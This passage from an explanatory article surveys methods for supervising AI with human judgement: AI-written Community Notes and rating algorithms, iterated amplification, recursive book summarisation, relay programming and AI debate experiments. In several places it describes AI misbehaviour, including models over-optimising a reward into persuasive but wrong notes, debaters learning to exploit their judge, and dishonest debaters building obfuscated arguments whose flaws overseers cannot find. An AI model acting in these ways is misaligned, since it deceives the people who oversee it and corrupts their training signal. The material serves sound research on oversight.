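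The success rate of 88.8% leaves those notes out. Counting them as failures would lower it to about 26%. R Street doesn't give the same breakdown for human notes, so the two groups can't be compared on this stricter measure.

The AI and human writers also had different tasks. X offers AI writers only posts that enough users have flagged, while people can write about any post. AI writers could only call a post misleading, whereas 17.6% of the human notes said a post was not misleading.

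Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok, the chatbot from X's sister company xAI, to search the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note. The AI writer wrote no note for 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone. Both researchers had worked on the RLCF proposal, but they improved this writer by reading its notes and changing the prompts and checks by hand, not by training it with RLCF.

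Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 notes written by the AI with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 18% of the human notes, the same share that R Street found for AI notes in general. Much of the gap R Street found between AI and human notes may therefore come from the choice of posts.

X displayed only 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, which they attribute to timing. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and when a post had both AI and human notes, the human one came first 66% of the time. The typical AI note therefore got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and the penalty on notes with few ratings lowered the AI notes' scores. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged slightly higher than human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

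Individual ratings also favoured the AI. On the scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored its notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases. These results cover only one AI writer, and X labels AI notes as such, so some raters may have been judging the label. They are still reasonable evidence that AI notes can match human ones in volunteers' ratings.

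### Why a helpful note may be wrong

Neither study checked whether the notes were true. The designers argue that high scores should go with accuracy because people who disagree about most things tend to agree on a note only when it is accurate. They cite a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that found the COVID-19 vaccine notes it reviewed to be highly accurate.

The argument works for mistakes that come from taking sides, but bridging leaves other correlated errors in the reward. If one side accepts a false claim because it flatters their party, the other side will reject it, and the formula attributes the difference to slant. A mistake that both sides make is counted in $i_n$. Suppose a false note has a calm tone and an impressive link, and 80% of each side approve it without opening the link. Scored as in the earlier example, it would get 0.6, twice the score of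 a true note that only one side accepts.

Training could make those remaining errors more common. The designers' experience came mostly from notes that people wrote, before anyone proposed training a model to write notes that score well. Li, De and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for predicted helpfulness may learn to write notes that are persuasive, apparently neutral and wrong, and that better models will more easily assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Human raters still judge each finished note, but they may miss the results of this over-optimisation, because the features that the reward model wrongly scores highly are likely to be ones that misled the raters it learned from.

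The reasons that raters ticked in Li and Bakker's study suggest that the AI notes scored higher more because of their sourcing and tone than because they avoided errors. Among raters who liked the notes at least somewhat, 58% credited the AI notes with good sources, against 51% for the human notes. Among less satisfied raters, 24% called the AI notes incorrect, against 23% for the human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. The better sourcing was at least partly real, because the AI cited websites that independent assessors rate as more reliable, though that doesn't guarantee that the cited page supports the note.

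A careful fact-checker would open the link, reject the false note, and approve the true one however many people disliked it. The volunteers' system, by design, fails to approve a true note that many people dislike. Baxter and colleagues argue that a correct note is of little use if half its readers think it is unfair, and that displaying it could reduce trust in all the other notes. They also say that professional fact-checks were too slow. By their account, notes took about five hours to appear early in the Israel–Hamas war, and professionals published some of the same corrections two to four days later.

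Both arguments are weaker when the ratings serve as a training reward, because training can wait a week for a verdict and no reader has to trust the fact-checker. A developer could have specialists check a sample of notes and give the bridging reward only to notes likely to pass such a check. Han and colleagues suggested a similar rule, which counts user approval only for answers that are already helpful enough. Li, De and colleagues suggest giving raters AI tools for checking sources.

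### Notes that offend nobody

Li, De and colleagues expect a simple version of RLCF to produce bland notes. If one cautious style reliably earns a high score, training does not push the model to try others. The notes could then all sound alike, and people who write in a livelier way might stop writing notes. They suggest an extra reward for notes that differ in style, framing or research. That reward would need careful limits, because an original note can still be unhelpful.

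The score can also influence which subjects get corrections. Baxter and colleagues say that people who disagree about most things can still agree that a video shows a bombing from two years ago. They are less likely to agree on whether a true statistic gives a false impression. In R Street's data, X displayed 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment, 15.8% of those on politics and 13.2% of those on war. An operator who wanted the highest success rate would write about celebrities, although a false claim about a war may do far more harm.

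Raters can choose only among existing notes, so the variety of writers matters as well. According to the headline of a May 2026 *Indicator* report that Li and Bakker cite, eight AI bots were writing half of all notes on X. If several of those bots use the same underlying model, they may overlook the same facts, and no rule for combining ratings can add those facts to the notes.

### More notes than people can rate

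AI writers can produce notes far faster than volunteers can read them. If a rating takes a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, raters spent about 43,100 hours on AI notes in seven months. R Street calculates that X received 304 ratings for every AI note it displayed and 908 for every human one, and concludes that AI notes use raters' time three times as efficiently. AI and human writers choose different posts, which affects this comparison too.

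Volunteers spent about 6,900 of those hours rating AI notes as unnecessary, the most common complaint about AI notes in R Street's data. Li and Bakker's raters also made this complaint more often about AI notes than about human ones. Some of the unnecessary notes corrected jokes. One accurately explained the origin of a meme character, but the post was a pop-culture joke. An AI writer with no limit on its output faces no penalty for such a mistake, while dozens of volunteers may each spend a minute or two rating the note.

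A large number of new notes can also keep good ones from being displayed, even if raters approve of them at the same rate, because each note gets fewer ratings. In the earlier example of the penalty, a note with 70% approval on both sides scores 0.44 after 40 ratings. If the same raters have twice as many notes to rate and this one gets only 20 ratings, its score is 0.4 and X doesn't display it.

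Truong and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the number of ratings matters. When every simulated rater judged every note, the algorithm failed to show just 1.3% of the notes that deserved to be shown. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it failed to show 30–40%, even if all the raters were honest and unpolarised, though the notes in that simulation were also more varied. The supply of volunteers may also fall short. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 63% of writers who started in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

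R Street proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with a good record. It estimates that with enough ratings, 6,193 of the 7,040 neglected AI notes would be displayed. This assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, which seems optimistic. The policy would also favour the few bots that already write a large share of the notes. Li, De and colleagues propose reusing approved notes when the same claim appears again. X already does this for pictures and videos, so one approved note can appear on many copies. It is hard to decide when two posts are similar enough, and a mistaken match would put an approved note on a post where nobody wanted it.

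### Organised raters

Volunteers can also work together to keep accurate notes from appearing. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's published code on simulated ratings, because nobody knows the intentions of real raters. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters as on X. The researchers gave every note a true helpfulness and slant, so they could tell when the algorithm was wrong.

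Some of the raters then marked down every helpful note that leaned towards one side and rated all other notes honestly. When these coordinated raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm displayed none of the helpful notes they targeted. Notes that leaned the other way were almost unaffected, so someone who checked their quality would have found nothing wrong. In simulations with polarised raters, or with raters who preferred to judge notes from one side, a coordinated group of between 5% and 19% of raters was enough to suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

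The algorithm has a filter that should catch such people by removing raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the final verdicts. But if enough raters coordinate, they change the verdicts, and the filter then classes them as reliable. The Dawid–Skene method fails in the same way when most raters copy one chatbot.

The simulation makes assumptions that favour the attackers. They can recognise a helpful note and its slant, and they never lapse or quarrel. The 20% is also a share of all raters, which would be a very large group on X, where about 1.4 million people have enrolled. But the simulated raters behave exactly as the formula assumes, disagreeing along a single dimension, and real people may be harder to model.

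X's full system also has protections beyond the core formula and the filter. According to its documentation, Community Notes gives more weight to raters who are good at predicting what people with different viewpoints will find helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated raters could also make some weaker notes appear to have broad support, and reports that X has introduced countermeasures. It lists other safeguards too, including detecting groups of accounts that rate together, predicting whether a note's status will change, and waiting for more ratings before settling the status of a promising note. The live system may therefore withstand more than the simulated one, but the simulation can't show how much more.

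Under RLCF, the effects of a successful campaign could continue after it ended. The reward model would learn from the campaigners' ratings to score a certain kind of note as unhelpful, and the AI would stop writing such notes. Volunteers would then see fewer of them to rate, so new ratings would do little to correct the mistake.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes displayed from one side, although the algorithm's estimates of slant become less reliable during an attack. They also recommend encouraging volunteers to rate notes from both sides. A developer collecting ratings for training could assign notes to raters at random, so that no group could concentrate its ratings on the notes it wanted to target. Volunteers on X choose which notes they rate, and some might leave if they lost that choice.

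## Splitting a judgement among many people: book summaries and relay programming

A volunteer on X can read a note, open its link and rate it in a few minutes. Nobody can judge a summary of a long novel they haven't read, or a plan for a city's public transport, that quickly. If a developer waited to see how the transport plan turned out, each new result would take ten years to arrive, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Asking users whether they are satisfied is much quicker, but the paper warned, years before the GPT-4o update, that a model trained on such answers might learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

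They proposed decomposition instead, in which people also decide how to combine the judgements of the parts.

### A tree of small questions

Suppose someone has to decide which of two transport plans is better. That person could ask three others each to compare the plans on one point: how useful they are, what they cost or what could go wrong. The person asked about cost could in turn ask others about construction, maintenance and the disruption caused by building work. Each person uses the answers they get back to answer the question they were asked. The first person's verdict can then serve as a reward.

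Christiano calls an idealised version of this tree HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", because every human in it can consult others who work in the same way. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that tested the idea with real people, gives a concrete version. In its example, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If the copies have 100 assistants each, and so do those assistants, the tree contains just over a million people. Working 15 minutes each, they do about 126 years of full-time work in total.

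Combining the answers takes judgement. For instance, the person at the top of the transport tree must decide how much extra money is worth spending to prevent delays. The tree therefore relies on human values at every level, whereas an average or a vote applies one fixed rule to everyone's scores.

### Training a model to imitate the tree

No developer can hire a million people for each question, so iterated amplification replaces most of them with a model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic step, Amp(M), as a human answering a question with access to a model M. The developer trains the model to imitate the answers that come out of this procedure, then repeats it with the improved model:

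$$M_{t+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_t)$$

where $M_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds. At first the model's answers are useless, so the human can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to copy those answers. The human can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for the model. Once the model has learned those answers too, the human can move on to harder questions still. In effect, each round adds another level to the tree that the model imitates.

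Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems. In one, the model had to find an item's position after the same shuffle was repeated up to 63 times. To find its position after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it is after eight, and then where an item starting there would be after eight more. The model learned the five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas the directly trained model needed tens of millions of solved problems.

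These savings would matter a lot if people had to supply the examples, but in this experiment a hand-written program split the questions. Christiano and colleagues say the results therefore provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

### Summarising a novel in pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which OpenAI tried decomposition with human raters. The task was to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. The model, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or about 1,500 words.

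A simple program divided each book into about 200 passages, cutting at chapter breaks or other gaps where it could. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took four levels.

| Level | What the model summarised | Maximum length of summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
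| 1 | 10–13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens |
| 2 and above | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |

The model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to give it some idea of the story so far.

At level 0, a rater read a passage and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two model-written ones. At higher levels, the rater read summaries from the level below instead of the book. The best available model usually wrote these, because having people write them would have cost too much. The guidelines asked for summaries that were accurate and coherent and included everything important. At higher levels, they also asked raters to consider whether a summary described larger themes instead of listing events.

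Raters judged each summary only against the text it summarized. If a level 0 summary was wrong, a level 1 rater who followed the instructions would reward a summary that repeated the mistake.

Splitting the work saved a lot of time. A rater took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to write a summary, which is more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took.

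The model first learned to imitate the raters' summaries and was then trained with RLHF on their comparisons. One policy wrote the summaries at every level, but each summary received its own reward. If a level 0 summary left out a clue and this ruined the summary of the whole book, the policy received no penalty for the omission.

Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books published in 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two raters read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received those scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average.

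The scores for whole books were also significantly lower than those for summaries at any single level. If OpenAI had checked only the smaller tasks, it would have overestimated how well the system worked.

### What the summaries lost

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater who had read only the passage could easily have approved this. Careful rating of the higher-level summaries would then make the mistake worse, since a rater who reads that someone has proposed to the heroine should insist on including it. A single rater who had read the whole chapter would have caught the mistake.

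Raters complained most often that the model confused the characters and credited them with each other's actions. It also omitted essential information. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out the fact that he had been president. The model had trouble with flashbacks too, and its summaries often read like lists of events.

All six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked in the top 11 by the average score of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence, but it would make sense if a passage from a history book is easier to understand on its own than a page of dialogue from a novel.

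Training on the upper levels didn't help as expected. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on summaries of those passages, did about as well as one trained on whole trees. The last model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before. Raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so mistakes at lower levels may have made the training data for higher levels less reliable. But the researchers had no good explanation for the decline and could not rule out a bug.

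They suggest letting raters at every level consult the original text when a summary looks confused. This would have required a model that could read more text at once, and it would have made the raters' task harder. The tree already made some mistakes easier to trace, because anyone who doubted a statement in the final summary could follow it down to the passage it came from.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a way to summarise books, since current models can read a whole novel at once. But raters read no faster than they did in 2021, so a developer who wants human judgements of book summaries must still pay for 12 hours of reading, split the book up, or let people rate summaries of books they haven't read.

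### Programming in ten-minute turns

OpenAI's program divided books by a fixed rule. Ought instead built a web app called Relay to explore how people would choose to divide a problem when they didn't have to follow a tree of questions and answers (*2018 12 31 progress update*, 2018). Goldhaber and Evans describe the results in *solving math problems by relay*.

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and working code. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Working alone, one of them would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle.

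The players solved four of the 40 puzzles they started, but they spent only 48 hours on all the puzzles together. Each puzzle got about seven turns on average, and only 25 had more than five. On another puzzle, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relays with people working alone, and conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient.

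The longest relay involved 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. No player found the mistake in their ten minutes, given the size of the puzzle and of the code they had inherited. A single programmer working for several hours would have had a much better chance, because that person would have had to learn the code only once.

One participant recalled receiving ten-page documents that sometimes took the whole turn to read and had no clear next step. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players labelled their notes to show others what they could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

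Relay's inefficiency is not in itself an argument against iterated amplification, because Christiano and colleagues' method requires only that several copies of a model do better than one, however much time they waste. Few players could have solved one of these puzzles in a single ten-minute turn, so the four successes are modest evidence in the method's favour. But the relay was easier than HCH in an important way, because every player could see the original puzzle. One of the organisers said afterwards that little could be concluded about the larger question. The puzzles, the teams or the software might have caused the poor results.

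Ought's next experiments, in 2019, used an app called Mosaic that showed people one sub-question and not the rest of the tree. Ought also tried factored evaluation, which is closer to producing a reward because people judge an argument instead of solving a problem. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a technical report from January 2020, covers arguments for claims about film reviews. To judge the claim that a reviewer disliked a film, one person could check that a quotation appears in the review and another could decide whether it expresses dislike. By September 2022 Ought was publishing software and a tutorial for building programs out of many small calls to language models.

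### How errors grow in a tree

Suppose each person in a tree asks three sub-questions, down to four levels below the top. The tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people. If each makes a mistake 1% of the time, and any mistake ruins the final answer, the chance of a correct answer is $0.99^{121}$, or about 30%.

Now suppose three people answer every question independently and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens about 0.03% of the time, so the whole tree succeeds about 96% of the time. This triples the number of answers needed but seems well worth it.

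The benefit of voting depends on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose that on 0.5% of questions all three people make the same mistake, and that each also makes separate mistakes 0.5% of the time. Each person is as accurate as before, but the vote removes almost all the separate mistakes and none of the shared ones, so the tree succeeds only about 54% of the time. Even with a thousand people on every question, it would succeed only about 55% of the time.

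| People per question | 121 questions | 364 questions (one more level) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 3% |
| Three, independent errors | 96% | 90% |
| Three, half of errors shared | 54% | 16% |

Assuming that every mistake is fatal is pessimistic. In the book experiment, many mistakes about single passages must have concerned details that never reached the final summary. If only one mistake in ten affects the answer, the tree with one person per question succeeds 89% of the time. In Christiano and colleagues' toy tasks, answers that needed one more level of splitting were slightly less accurate, because each depended on several correct answers from the level below.

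### Good answers to the wrong question

People can also misread a sub-question. Suppose someone is asked which transport plan costs less, and they count construction but not maintenance. In the tree of 121 people, the 39 people working under them would then do sound work on the wrong question. Having three people answer each of those questions wouldn't help, because they would all be following the same mistaken instructions. A missing line in a rubric has a similar effect.

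Longer explanations don't necessarily solve this. Goldhaber mentions an experiment in which people took turns using a tool and passed advice to the next person. Receiving a theory of how the tool worked could make people do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

A tree can also produce a harmful result even when every part looks harmless. Someone who wants to cut down a stop sign could ask which tools cut through a steel post, when a certain junction is quiet and how much a road sign weighs. A rater who saw the whole request would recognise the plan, but one who saw only one of these questions would reasonably reward a helpful answer. The developer could attach the original request to every sub-question, but then everyone would have more to read, and for a large task the request might be hundreds of pages long.

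### Christiano's two remedies

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way to make rare failures even less frequent. Three people, or three copies of a model, discuss a question and each propose an answer. Each then votes for every answer they find acceptable, and the procedure picks at random among the answers with the most votes. If one of the three has failed, the other two should still recognise each other's answers as good. Two of the three will hardly ever fail together if failures are rare and independent.

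The developer would alternate this with the amplification step. Suppose a person asks three helpers one sub-question each, and all four people fail 1% of the time. If any one failure spoils the answer, the answer will be wrong about 3.9% of the time. If three independent groups each answer the question this way, and the majority is right whenever at least two groups are, the failure rate falls to about 0.45%. Together, the groups are then more capable and more reliable than any one person in them, so the model can safely learn from their combined answer.

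Voting is harder when a question has many good answers. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely. If people who give different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting cannot reduce the 1% chance of choosing the bad one. Three raters who summarise the same chapter will write three different summaries, and having to compare them leaves less time for the chapter. If the work takes several steps, all three also need to understand the plan so that the others can carry on when one fails. The relay players had the same difficulty carrying on from the notes they inherited.

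Recent AI work has had impressive results on tasks where these difficulties don't arise. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes a system called MAKER, which used votes among language-model answers to complete a million steps without an error. To have a 90% chance of doing that, a system can make a mistake on only about one step in ten million. But software could check MAKER's steps against a fixed standard, and tasks like that need human raters least.

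For tasks without such a standard, lack of independence is again the problem. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests using three instances of the same language model to analyse a patient's symptoms. Three copies of one model probably share most of their misconceptions, since Kohli's nine different models were worth only about two independent judges. Voting also makes the result worse if a trick fools most of the voters.

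Christiano's second proposal, security amplification, is meant for such cases. The goal is to make inputs that cause failure, such as a trick phrase or an argument that is more convincing than it should be, much harder to find. His suggested method, meta-execution, prevents anyone from seeing the whole input. One person might see a single word, while another might learn only that the sentence describes some unnamed thing as having a certain property. An attacker would then have to anticipate how all these people would put the pieces together.

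This protection comes from withholding context, but a lack of context caused the *Pride and Prejudice* mistake. The whole system may also be vulnerable to an attack that each person in it would resist. One critic argued that a meta-execution system can run any computer program, including one supplied by an attacker. Clerks in an office could run such a program by each following a few simple rules, even if none of them knew what the office was calculating.

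Christiano paid prizes for such criticism. *Prize for probable problems* lists $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai and the discussion around it, about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction from people) in small pieces. Another $3,000 went to a comment about security amplification. Christiano later added a note to his proposal that meta-execution could not work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

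### Judgements that may not divide

Assembly lines and markets show that people can divide a great deal of work. Critics of Christiano's approach accept this, but argue that a general method for supervising AI has to divide nearly every problem it is used on, and that one indivisible sub-problem can make the method fail.

Wu and colleagues give an example from fiction. A novelist may show love or resentment building through small details scattered across many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so every rater is right to leave it out, and the final summary misses a main theme of the book. Adding more raters per passage would not fix this. Someone reading the whole book would notice the theme without looking for it.

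A larger or better-designed tree might recover the theme by asking about it directly. If the person at the top wondered whether two characters resented each other, raters could look for signs of that in every passage. Wu and colleagues tried something similar by adding a question about the book to every step of the tree. They judged that the results answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 with ordinary summaries. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that much of the information was lost because nobody at the lower levels knew what would matter. The method requires running the whole tree again for each question, and it works only if someone thinks of the question.

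The relay can't settle the dispute. Defenders of decomposition say they never expected a few dozen people to solve very hard problems this way, and that the method may need far larger trees and strategies that people develop over time. That may be true, but it means no affordable experiment with people could prove them wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general objection in a critique published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He thought that Christiano's replies to individual objections tended to make other difficulties worse, and he could see no concrete set-up in which the whole scheme would work. For example, small pieces deprive raters of the context they need to judge well, but making the pieces larger brings back the problem of asking people to judge more than they can read.

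## Judging arguments that no participant can check in full: debate experiments with people

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, narrowing their argument until a person has to judge only the last point in dispute. In a tree of 121 questions, this method needs people to answer only one question instead of all 121.

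Two AI systems, called debaters, each state an answer to a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so training makes both better at winning. If honest arguments usually win, training should also make the debaters more honest. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without running a debate. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a reward model can take their place.

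Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice, the first debater, recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, the judge can decide by checking how long the service takes, without comparing beaches or weather.

### What a limited judge could decide

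To estimate how hard a problem debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a fast computer program. The program can settle problems in the class NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies a proof, when it works with a single AI system. With two debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

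Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 (2^20). Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

This result assumes optimal play, meaning both debaters always find the best move, however much computing it takes. In the example, Bob must know which half Alice has miscounted. With real debaters and human judges, the method also depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They considered this an empirical question, and their experiment, on images of handwritten digits, didn't involve human judges.

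### Physics questions and a dishonest debater

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI tested debate in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics question, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, and one was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

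The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, who rushed. The team replaced them with clever, motivated people who could question the debaters, but the debates remained unreliable even when these judges spent about an hour on them. This suggested that the main problem was the rules rather than careless judging. The rules gave a dishonest debater too many ways to avoid being caught, and the team kept changing them.

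| What went wrong | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater ignored questions and changed the subject | Each round ends with one disputed claim, and the next round is only about that claim |
| The dishonest debater used a phrase in two senses | The opponent may question an earlier copy of the debater |
| Claims were true one by one but misleading together | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
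| The dishonest debater kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty beat an honest 98% most of the time | Points depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The second rule, cross-examination, dealt with arguments that switch between two meanings of a term. An example is the argument that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could switch to the other meaning. Cross-examination let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from before the attack. The copy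 didn't know which step would need defending, so it had to choose one meaning and keep to it. Developers can save copies of an AI system, but human debaters had to approximate this, for instance by agreeing to go back and replay part of the debate.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that none of these rules solved. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

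They give a method from formal logic. Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater has to defend it. The debater picks another statement, A, which both sides think is about 50% likely to be true. The debater then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it can't imply something false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

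Errors add up in a long argument as they do in a tree. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each independently 99.9% likely to be sound, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 37% (0.999^1,000). Suppose the argument contains exactly one flaw. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the judge must check 900 steps, which takes 75 hours at five minutes each. If a debater knows where the flaw is and points to it, the judge can check that step in five minutes.

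The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones may be just as long. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments about the physics questions. Each had around 30 claims when it was less than half finished, and an error in any one of many of those claims could have ruined the whole argument. An expert may know the answer from experience but be unable to break that knowledge into steps a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument a person can check may be too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

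As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so it is unclear how well hidden the flaws were. They thought the same problem might limit iterated amplification, since its tree of sub-questions can also include some that the model can't answer.

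Here the dishonest debater wins the reward in 999 debates out of 1,000, even though the honest debater tells the truth and the judge checks the chosen step correctly. A careful person who checked every step would find the flaw, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has time to do that.

### Later tests with human judges

Later experiments addressed the easier question of whether judges do better with a debate than with some alternative. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns about long reading passages and found no significant improvement. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) allowed longer debates. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a story that the judges hadn't. The judges saw quotations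 that the debaters chose, asked questions, and gave a probability for each possible answer.

The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates, and the probabilities they stated were more realistic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the consultant having obscured the relevant evidence.

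Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters and again hid the text from the judges, who included people and weaker models. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and more accurate still when the debaters were more persuasive. With a lone consultant, persuasiveness can instead reduce accuracy, as it did in an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), because judges agreed more often with stronger consultants.

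Consultancy is an easy comparison for debate to beat, because an expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time may be worse than no expert. A harder comparison gives the judge two consultants, one for each answer, who don't respond to each other. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, which used weak language models as judges, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

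Two recent studies recorded what people believed before they heard any argument. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Its 507 human judges each saw one exchange. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of 100 words.

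| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, consultants misled people with mainstream beliefs more than they misled others. These people's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a consultant disagreed with them.

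Carro and colleagues found a large gain from debate, but part of it comes from a low starting point. The debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead. With roughly 100 people in each group, that nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance. The OpenAI team wanted 90% accuracy, but a reward based on these verdicts would be wrong in 42% of debates.

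These results also do not show that obfuscated arguments are rare, because three turns of 100 words are too short for an argument with 1,000 steps. Irving has said that most experiments since 2020 were too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer studies in which well-trained judges engage deeply with a few questions and have to be right nearly every time.

All these experiments measure whether the judge picks the right answer, which is not quite the same as how well the verdicts train a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the reward as a separate question. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. In one, debate reduced exploitation of flaws in the reward compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, a weaker AI judge helped a model improve at mathematics, but the debaters also learned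 to exploit the judge, a form of over-optimisation.

### Prover–estimator debate

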